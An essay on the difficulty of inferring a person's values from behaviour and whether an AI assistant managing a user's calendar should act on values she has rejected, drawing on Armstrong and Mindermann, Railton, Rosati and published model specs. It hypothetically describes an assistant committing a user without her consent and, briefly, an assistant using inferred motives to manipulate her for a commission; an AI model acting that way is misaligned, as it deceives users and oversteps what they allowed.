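Someone who stops scrolling to read a furious tweet may be enjoying it, or she may want to know what her opponents are saying, or be unable to look away. Her behaviour depends on both what she wants and how she turns those wants into actions, but an observer sees only the behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how serious this problem is. They describe a person's goals by a *reward function* R, which gives a number to each action in each situation. A *planner* p turns the reward function into a *policy* π, which is what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all her rationality, biases and bad habits. The observer knows π and wants to find R, using the equation

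p(R) = π.

Any policy is compatible with every reward function, because there is always a planner that produces that policy whatever reward function it receives. Ruth could therefore have spent eleven years at the famous firm while strongly wanting obscurity, if she was very bad at getting what she wanted.

More observation won't help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

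The natural reply is that we should prefer the simplest explanation, and that a passion for obscurity combined with spectacular incompetence isn't simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. On this measure, three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- Ruth wants nothing, and just does what she does.
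- Ruth wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, and always does what she most wants.
- Ruth wants *not* to do exactly what she does in each situation, and always does what she least wants.

Any planner and reward function that fit Ruth's behaviour can generate it, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. Each absurd explanation is that description plus a few lines of code, so it is nearly as short as an explanation can be.

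The measure also doesn't distinguish between opposite values. Suppose a sensible explanation of Ruth's behaviour is that she wants status and is fairly good at getting it. If we put a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner, we get an explanation in which she wants to avoid status and is correspondingly bad at avoiding it. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, and the program for the second is hardly any longer.

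This result assumes a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are *longer* than the absurd ones, because sensible explanations must describe human biases in detail.

A more basic objection is that nobody believes the absurd explanations. People work out what their friends want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but conclude that people must share assumptions about what it is reasonable to want and what mistakes people tend to make. They call these *normative assumptions*, and argue that people could not have learned them from behaviour alone.

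This reply seems right, and it means that an assistant needs such assumptions too. In practice, it then matters whose assumptions the assistant has. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. The model in Yun and colleagues' study tended to infer autonomy where people reported tradition, which could also reflect a built-in assumption, though the study didn't test this.

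Knowing how someone reaches a decision can sometimes help us infer what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand and calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win. In that case, she has concluded from his confident expression that she will probably lose. If we could see whether she was going by her cards or by Bob's face, we could tell which she wanted.

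If Alice is human, we would normally watch what she does in other situations, such as when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but only because we already assume so much about how people behave.

### Thirty-four choices out of forty

Most disagreements about a user's values are between sensible explanations of their behaviour. Suppose a user called Leila tells her assistant that her family comes first. Over a year, the assistant records 40 occasions when work and family conflict, and she chooses work on 34 of them.

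Leila may value her standing at work more than she admits, she may fear that her employer will dismiss her, or she may be following a habit of staying late that she has kept since her first job. Suppose each explanation predicts that she will choose work 85 per cent of the time.

To see how much the record favours one explanation over another, we compare how probable each makes it. For any particular sequence of 34 choices for work and six for family, the probability is

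0.85³⁴ × 0.15⁶ ≈ 0.000000045.

The record is equally probable under all three explanations, so it does not change their relative probabilities. If the assistant began by giving standing a probability of 50 per cent, fear 30 per cent and habit 20 per cent, and ignored all other possibilities, it should end with the same figures. Ten times as many conflicts, with 340 choices for work, would make no difference.

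The record does provide very strong evidence against some other explanations. If Leila were disposed to choose her family 85 per cent of the time, the same sequence would be about 10²¹ times less probable. So the assistant can be confident that she will probably choose work next week. But it has no basis for writing "values career over family" in her profile instead of "worried about losing her job".

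To separate the explanations, the assistant needs situations in which they predict different things.

| What changes | If she values standing | If she fears dismissal | If she acts from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gets a post from which nobody can dismiss her | Still mostly work | Work much less often | Still mostly work |
| The extra work no longer earns her any credit, but her boss still insists on it | Work much less often | Still mostly work | Still mostly work |
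| She moves to an equally prestigious and equally insecure job with a different routine | Still mostly work | Still mostly work | Work less often, at least at first |

Suppose she gets the secure post and chooses work in eight of the next ten conflicts. If fear were driving her, we might expect her to choose work only 30 per cent of the time in this job. The new choices are about 190 times less probable on the fear explanation than on either of the others. The probability of fear therefore drops from 30 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, while standing rises to about 71 per cent and habit to about 29 per cent. The ten new choices nearly rule out fear, which the first 40 couldn't do, but they don't help to decide between standing and habit.

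This calculation assumes that a fear of dismissal would fade once Leila's job was secure, but it might not. Leila could know that her job is secure and still feel sick when she leaves at five, just as the man with the spider phobia fears a spider he knows can't hurt him. If her fear is like that, we should expect her to go on choosing work in the secure post, and her choice there won't distinguish fear from the other explanations. So even this test depends on an assumption about how her mind works, as Armstrong and Mindermann would expect.

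Her feelings could help show which motive she has. If a client cancels a project that would have kept her at work all weekend, someone who wanted the credit would probably be disappointed, while someone who was afraid would probably be relieved. A log of her choices wouldn't include her reaction, but she might well mention it in conversation.

The assistant should also check what it has counted. Perhaps Leila's family lives on her salary, and she stayed late on many of those evenings because she was worried about the rent. The software recorded those evenings as choices of work over family, but she may have stayed for her family's sake.

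The easiest way to find out is to ask Leila. If she says she would be home by five every day with a secure job, that is some evidence that she stays late out of fear, though people often predict their own behaviour badly. If she later gets the secure post and still stays until eight, she may have predicted this no better than the assistant did.

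## Whether an assistant should count an unendorsed value as the user's

Suppose Leila's assistant shows her its record of the year, with 34 choices for work and six for family, and tells her that her standing at work seems to matter more to her than her family does. She checks a dozen entries against her memory and finds no errors. She accepts that anyone looking at the record would draw the same conclusion. Then she asks herself whether her standing really matters more than her family, thinks about her parents and her last promotion, and answers no.

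That Friday, Leila's firm asks whether she will spend the following weekend with a client in Lisbon. Her father's seventieth birthday lunch is on the Sunday. She lets the assistant handle her email and calendar, so it could accept or decline for her.

### Leila is not in analysis

Like the analysand, Leila ascribes an attitude to herself on evidence, considers what the attitude is about, and finds that she can't avow it. But the analysand's judgment about Tom flatly contradicts her feeling, since either he betrayed her or he didn't. Leila enjoyed her promotion and readily says that standing matters to her, but she rejects the ranking.

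A person can keep a ranking of values while making many choices that seem to go against it. On each of the 34 occasions, Leila was choosing between a piece of work and one evening, and she may have thought each time that her family could spare her. If so, she made 34 small decisions without adding them up, and never decided that work mattered more. Nothing like this could explain the analysand's feeling, which isn't a sum of smaller feelings about Tom.

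Moran could stipulate that the analysand has the feeling her analyst describes, but nobody can stipulate that Leila has the value, and her record fits a fear of dismissal or a habit of staying late equally well. The analysand also discussed her dreams and memories with someone who could watch her face while she talked, whereas Leila has only a list of choices that software had already sorted into "work" and "family".

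The analysand and Leila differ most in what happens after they accept the evidence. The analysand has agreed to treatment, and she and her analyst both aim to work through the feeling. If he is wrong about it, she will keep bringing him dreams and memories that don't fit. He also doesn't answer Tom's letters for her. Leila only asked for help with her calendar. Nobody has agreed to work through anything with her, and an assistant that is wrong about her may keep acting on the mistake in hundreds of small decisions she never looks at.

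This affects how an assistant should interpret Leila's no. A psychoanalyst may sometimes have grounds for hearing a patient's no as resistance, and has months or years to find out whether that was right. If an assistant treated Leila's no as another symptom, nothing she said could count as evidence against its inference.

Leila is better off in one respect than the analysand, who can't stop her dreams by deciding that Tom was innocent. Leila can turn down Lisbon this afternoon, whatever kept her at work on all those other evenings.

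### Her record and her word

One argument for counting the value as hers starts from the idea that actions speak louder than words:

1. What a person does is often better evidence of what she values than what she says.
2. Leila's choices favour her standing over her family.
3. So she probably values her standing more.
4. An assistant should serve what its user values.
5. So the assistant should treat standing as Leila's priority and accept the assignment.

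The first premise is often true. Leila's parents have heard her say for a year that family comes first, and they could reasonably think the assistant naive if it believed her.

But Leila has already accepted the record, and when she answers no, she is saying which of two things she takes to be more important. The record would be a good reason to doubt her if she predicted that she would be home more next year, and it is a good reason to ask whether she means what she says. Neither she nor anyone else can learn from the record which of the two deserves to come first.

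The argument also depends on what "values" means. If valuing something is having a settled tendency to choose it, the third step may be right, but the fourth looks doubtful, because people have settled tendencies to do things they would rather nobody helped them do. If valuing something requires taking it as a reason, the fourth step is plausible, but 34 late evenings are not enough to establish the third.

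### What she stands to lose

A friend of Leila's who didn't care whether she was consistent might still worry about harm to her. If Leila cares about her standing, losing it will hurt her, whether or not she approves of caring about it. An assistant that ignores this will turn down work that she will be hurt to lose. The friend concludes that the assistant should count the value as hers to avoid hurting her.

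Most of this is right, and Watson also counted the misery of a frustrated desire as a kind of reason. But missing her father's birthday may hurt her too, so the risk of harm doesn't by itself favour Lisbon. The assistant could take her likely distress into account by telling her, for example, that the firm stopped offering such trips to two colleagues who declined them. It would then treat her concern for standing as a fact relevant to her welfare, and she could still decide for herself.

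The friend's argument is stronger when Leila can't decide in time. Suppose she is on a long flight and the offer of a promotion lapses at midnight. If the assistant doesn't reply, she loses the promotion just as if she had refused it. The assistant should first look for a reply she can undo, such as asking the firm to wait until Monday. If the firm won't wait, the assistant has to guess what she would say, and it can reasonably base the guess on her record and what she has told it. It doesn't need to guess about Lisbon, because Leila is at her desk and the assistant can ask her.

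### Railton's adviser and Rosati's demand

Perhaps Leila would endorse the ranking if she knew more. In the 1980s, Peter Railton proposed, roughly, that what is good for a person is what she would want her actual self to want if she had full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and made no mistakes in reasoning. Philosophers call this better-informed self her *ideal adviser*.

Railton describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to have clear fluids instead. Railton asks what the informed Lonnie would want *for* the actual one because the two may need different things. Someone who knew everything would not need a guidebook, for example, but he could still want his ignorant self to have one.

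With this theory, a defender of the inferred value can argue as follows:

1. What is good for Leila is what a fully informed Leila would want for her.
2. A fully informed Leila would want her to put her standing first.
3. So putting her standing first is good for her, although she now rejects it.
4. An assistant may act for its user's good.
5. So the assistant may accept the assignment.

Connie Rosati attacked theories like the one in the first premise in a 1995 article. Norlin (1995) writes in a review that the adviser in such a theory has to grasp, both intellectually and imaginatively, the ways her life might go. According to Norlin, Rosati first objects that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. This is no problem for Lonnie, who wants to feel better and so would listen to someone who knew about dehydration. But suppose Leila's adviser became fully informed by living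 vividly through thirty years as a senior partner, and now finds family lunches dull. Leila could accept that the adviser knows more than she does and still wonder why the adviser's tastes should count.

Rosati turned this into a two-part condition in 1996. Something can be good for Leila only if her adviser would care about it for her, and only if Leila herself, under ordinary good conditions for reflection, would care about what such an adviser wanted for her. She can reach those conditions for reflection, which include things such as being awake, sober and calm, and not overlooking information that is easy to get. So Leila as she is now has to accept the adviser's standing to advise her. She might accept that standing on how much she would mind if the firm passed her over, but not on whether her father's birthday matters.

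Rosati also doubted that one person could appreciate all the possible lives at once. A person may need a kind of impatience to feel what is good about a life of ambition, and that impatience would keep her from feeling what is good about a slow Sunday with her parents. An adviser who had experienced both might then have no single point of view from which to compare them.

Some philosophers think Rosati is wrong to require a connection with caring, because something could benefit a person who was incapable of caring about it. If they are right, Leila could benefit from putting her standing first even though she will never care about it that much. But it would be good for her in the way vitamins are, which is no reason to call the ranking *her* value.

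The second premise is harder to defend than the first. The adviser is supposed to be free of ignorance and haste, but Leila made her 34 choices at six in the evening with a full inbox. Those choices are very weak evidence of what she would want after fully imagining both lives. Partners at her firm who are now in their sixties would know more about one of those lives, and they might recommend either one.

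Even if the second premise were true, the assistant would be overriding what Leila now thinks in favour of what a better version of her would supposedly think. *Internal and External Paternalism* treats appeals to a person's ideal self as raising questions about paternalism in their own right, and counts a person's ends, values and reasons among her evaluative judgements, which seems to fit this case. The assistant's appeal to her ideal self would not give Leila any less cause to complain about being overruled.

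### A commitment made by attribution

The record may not show a value at all. On the earlier figures, an assistant that accepts Lisbon because of the record has an even chance of serving something she values. If she is acting from fear, it has sent her away to placate an employer who may have no intention of dismissing her. If she is acting from habit, she misses the lunch for nothing. Even with the ten further choices from a secure post, the chance of such a mistake would be nearly three in ten.

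Even if the assistant knew that Leila values her standing more, it would lack the authority to accept. The secretary who sorted job applications by her employer's prejudice also lacked authority, although she had read the pattern correctly.

Another reason for this is that accepting the invitation commits Leila. If the assistant writes that she would be glad to come, the client books a table, a colleague who might have gone makes other plans, and Leila owes them both something if she backs out. When a person avows an attitude, she commits herself. Here the assistant has only attributed an attitude to Leila, but this commits her as if she had avowed it.

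Human assistants accept invitations without asking all the time, and nobody minds, because their employers have told them what to accept or have let similar decisions stand. If Leila had never discussed the matter, an assistant that accepted a routine meeting would be doing its job. But she has considered the ranking and rejected it, so an assistant that relies on it can hardly claim that she left the matter to its discretion.

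### Thirty-five out of forty-one

Acting on the value may also entrench it, just as the gambler undid his resolution by relying on his record. If the assistant accepts Lisbon and adds the weekend to the record, the record will show that Leila chose work 35 times out of 41. After ten such acceptances, the figure will be 44 out of 50, or 88 per cent, although Leila herself will have made none of the last ten choices.

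A developer could fix the arithmetic by having the software mark which choices it made. The effects on other people are harder to fix. Leila's firm would learn that she says yes and would ask her first next time. Her parents might start holding birthdays without her. A year later she would have fewer chances to choose her family, and she would have to give up more to take each one.

The comparison with the gambler isn't exact, because he consulted his record himself and Leila may never look at hers again. She is more like a man trying to drink less whose friends keep ordering him drinks. How strong the effect on her would be is an empirical question that the gambler's case can't settle.

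Turning down weekend work would also become entrenched, as Leila got used to being at home and the firm got used to asking other people. But she would be pleased to find this had happened, because she thinks she ought to turn the work down.

### Four replies to the firm

The assistant could handle the Lisbon request in at least four ways.

| Policy | What the assistant does on Friday | What can go wrong |
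|---|---|---|
| Act on the inferred value | Accepts | It commits Leila to a ranking she has rejected |
| Ignore the inferred value | Declines, because she says that family comes first | She may want to make an exception, and her record suggests she would |
| Use it only to predict | Expects her to accept, and looks up flights she can cancel | The firm still has no reply |
| Ask her | Passes on the request and waits | It interrupts her, and the wording may influence her answer |

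An assistant that ignores the value is also deciding for Leila, even though ignoring it seems the most respectful policy. "Family comes first" is a general statement, and most people who say it would still miss some lunches for some jobs. If Leila behaves as she has before, there is an 85 per cent chance that she would have said yes. She may be wrong to say yes, but the assistant would be taking the decision away from her on the basis of one sentence.

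Prediction avoids this and can be useful. If Leila usually accepts weekend work late on a Friday when she is tired, the assistant could bring her the request on Saturday morning. It could also warn her that client work on the last three weekends continued into Monday. Neither requires her to endorse what the assistant has inferred.

However, an assistant that knows what motivates someone can also use that knowledge to influence her. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of a person's values to deceive or misdirect her. For example, if the company that built Leila's assistant earned a commission on flights, the assistant might mention how impressed the client would be. Leila would feel understood and fly to Lisbon. So a rule that allows prediction must also restrict what the predictions are used for.

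Asking is the only one of the four policies that gets the firm a reply and leaves the decision with Leila. Forty conflicts a year is less than one a week, so she could answer a question about each without much trouble. For smaller matters, such as which of two meetings to move, she would soon want the assistant to decide without asking.

Experiments on choice blindness suggest that the wording of the question matters. Asking "You usually put work first, so shall I accept?" invites her to predict her own choice, while asking "The firm wants you in Lisbon on the weekend of your father's lunch. Do you want to go?" invites her to think about Lisbon and the lunch. The assistant can show her her record if she wants to see it, but it shouldn't offer the record as a reason to go.

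The assistant also has to accept Leila's answer. Moran mentions someone who settles a question by flipping a coin and then flips it again to make sure. The second flip undoes the first, because the person had agreed to let the first one decide. If Leila says no and the assistant asks whether she is certain, given her history, it turns her decision back into a topic for research. Asking once before a serious mistake is reasonable, but asking habitually would leave her unable to settle anything.

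Suppose Leila writes back, "Yes, tell them I'll go. I know I shouldn't." She has authorised the trip without endorsing the value behind it, and her authorisation should decide whether the assistant sends the email. If the assistant could act only on what she endorses, it would wrongly have to refuse, holding her to her better judgment when she never gave it that job. The policy should therefore let the assistant follow her instructions, within the usual limits, but leave "values career over family" out of her profile unless she comes to agree with it.

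### Values cards

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act on what people intend or value, have tried asking people on a larger scale. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman had a chatbot interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about how a model should respond to three deliberately divisive prompts, including a request for advice about abortion. The interviews produced *values cards*, which each describe what a person finds important in a particular situation.

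Klingefjord and colleagues start from Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in making choices and that are "not merely instrumental". Someone choosing a restaurant for a meal with an old friend may want it to be open and to be intimate enough for a real conversation. Only the wish for intimacy expresses a value, because the wish for an open restaurant reflects nothing she wants to honour or cherish. In the abortion case, one criterion from the interviews was whether the model could encourage the person to make her own choice without imposing another agenda.

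Cards like this could help Leila, because "family" and "standing" are single words of the kind that Klingefjord and colleagues find too vague to guide a model. In an interview about Lisbon, she might say that she wants to be there when her father tells his stories, and that she wants colleagues to count on her in a crisis. The first wish clearly matters for a seventieth birthday, but the second hardly matters for a routine client visit. She might find that she had been comparing two words and had no real conflict to resolve.

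Participants also judged which of two cards was wiser for a given situation. Klingefjord and colleagues combined these judgements into a *moral graph*, which they proposed as a target for training models. In one way this meets Rosati's demand, because people as they are now decide which values have a claim on them. But they meant the graph to guide how a model treats everyone, so although it could show Leila which values other Americans thought wise, her assistant would still need to ask her about Lisbon.

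Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. Participants also reported a better idea of what was important to them than before. These results are encouraging about how people experience the process, but they are weaker evidence that the cards were accurate, because people in the choice-blindness experiments readily defended answers they had never given. A harder test would be to alter some of the cards without telling participants and count how many objected.

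This weakness matters less for Leila's assistant than it would for a psychologist, because the assistant needs to know what she endorses now and doesn't need to know whether she valued it last year. Klingefjord and colleagues collected and combined the values but left the last stage of their plan, training a model on the graph, for future work.

### A landlord who forgives late rent

So far the value that Leila avows has also been the more attractive one, which makes it easy to favour what people endorse. In a contrasting case, a landlord called Desmond thinks that tenants who fall behind should suffer for it and that fear does them good. Over the past year his tenants were late with the rent 40 times, and he let it go 34 times. His assistant infers that he cares about their security. Desmond looks at the record and admits that something makes him go easy on them. He considers whether their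 security is worth protecting, decides that it isn't, and calls his leniency a weakness.

On Monday, a tenant is nine days late with the rent, and Desmond tells the assistant to start eviction proceedings. An assistant that acts on the inferred value would give her another month in his name. One that ignores the value would file the papers. One that uses the value only to predict what he will do might expect him to change his mind by Thursday and bring it up again then. If an assistant asked whether he meant it, he would say yes.

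In this case, acting on the inferred value gives the best result and asking gives the worst. Huckleberry Finn raises the same difficulty, because a helper who asked him as he set off in the canoe would have learned that he meant to turn Jim in.

The best reason for Desmond to be lenient is what eviction would do to the woman who is nine days late, and that reason doesn't depend on whether kindness is one of his real values. Even if he had evicted all 40 tenants, she would have just as much to lose, and the case for sparing her would be just as strong. An assistant could therefore object on her behalf, or refuse to help if the harm were serious enough, without counting kindness as his real value or pretending that he had asked for it.

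Anyone who counts Desmond's kindness as his own, but not Leila's ambition as hers, needs to point to a difference other than kindness being better. Their records have the same numbers, and each has considered the value and rejected it. If the moral difference is the only one left, anyone who relies on it should say openly that their reason is a moral one.

The assistant could still use Desmond's record by mentioning that this tenant was late last March, that he gave her three weeks, and that she paid in full. These are facts about the tenant, and they bear on whether evicting her makes sense even by his own standards. He may conclude that patience is worthwhile after all, and would then have a reason he could give her.

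### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

In the version of *Claude's Constitution* (21 January 2026) that was online in June, Anthropic asks Claude to pay attention to a user's "final goals", the deeper motives or objectives behind a request. If a user asks Claude to fix one bug, she probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it needn't fix them. Claude should also avoid assuming too much about what a user "really" wants "beyond what is reasonable", and ask her when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

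This example doesn't justify acting on Leila's supposed goal, because the programmer would confirm the goal at once, whereas Leila has considered hers and denied it. Anthropic also asks Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions within her own life and to give weight to her long-term flourishing. These could conflict if Leila chose Lisbon and Claude had reason to think she would regret it. In a comparable case, where a programmer wants a fix that Claude disagrees with, Anthropic says that Claude can voice its concerns but should respect the programmer's wishes.

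Anthropic uses reflective endorsement for a narrower purpose, to judge people's reliance on Claude: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection." For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it herself. Despite the word "would", this example doesn't require Railton's adviser, because she could confirm her preference after a moment's thought, under the ordinary conditions that Rosati had in mind.

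(Desmond's tenant would count for something too. Anthropic wants Claude to consider the wellbeing of people affected by a conversation even when it isn't acting on their behalf.)

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) lists misunderstood goals among the main risks, with the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all her files. It tells models to "reason about which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals", and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. A user's history can implicitly override only the weakest defaults, which OpenAI calls guidelines, such as avoiding swearing. Stronger defaults give way only to an explicit instruction.

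The rule most relevant to Lisbon dates from September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an assistant that acts in the world should keep to an "agreed-upon scope of autonomy", as a consultant keeps to a contract. It may act only with the user's explicit or implicit agreement about permitted actions, subgoals and costs. OpenAI last updated the Model Spec on 18 August 2026, but the changes it announced then were about other matters, such as how models should talk to teenagers.

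Leila agreed to 34 things herself, one at a time, which is different from agreeing that somebody else may accept the thirty-fifth. The word "implicit" still leaves some room to argue that she agreed to Lisbon by accepting so much other work. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* also says that models should help users "make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda, which fits better with asking her than with accepting for her.

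These documents set targets that models don't always meet. In OpenAI's own tests, overall compliance with the Model Spec was 72 per cent for GPT-4o and 87 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model from March 2026. These figures also cover things like tone and personality, so they don't measure how often a model stays within an agreed scope.

Leila could settle much of this by setting the scope herself. She might tell the assistant, "Turn down weekend work unless I say otherwise by Friday noon." She knows what she tends to say at six o'clock, so she would rely on the assistant much as a smoker relies on an aid to quitting. It would decline Lisbon without asking her again, under a rule that her record had helped her write.
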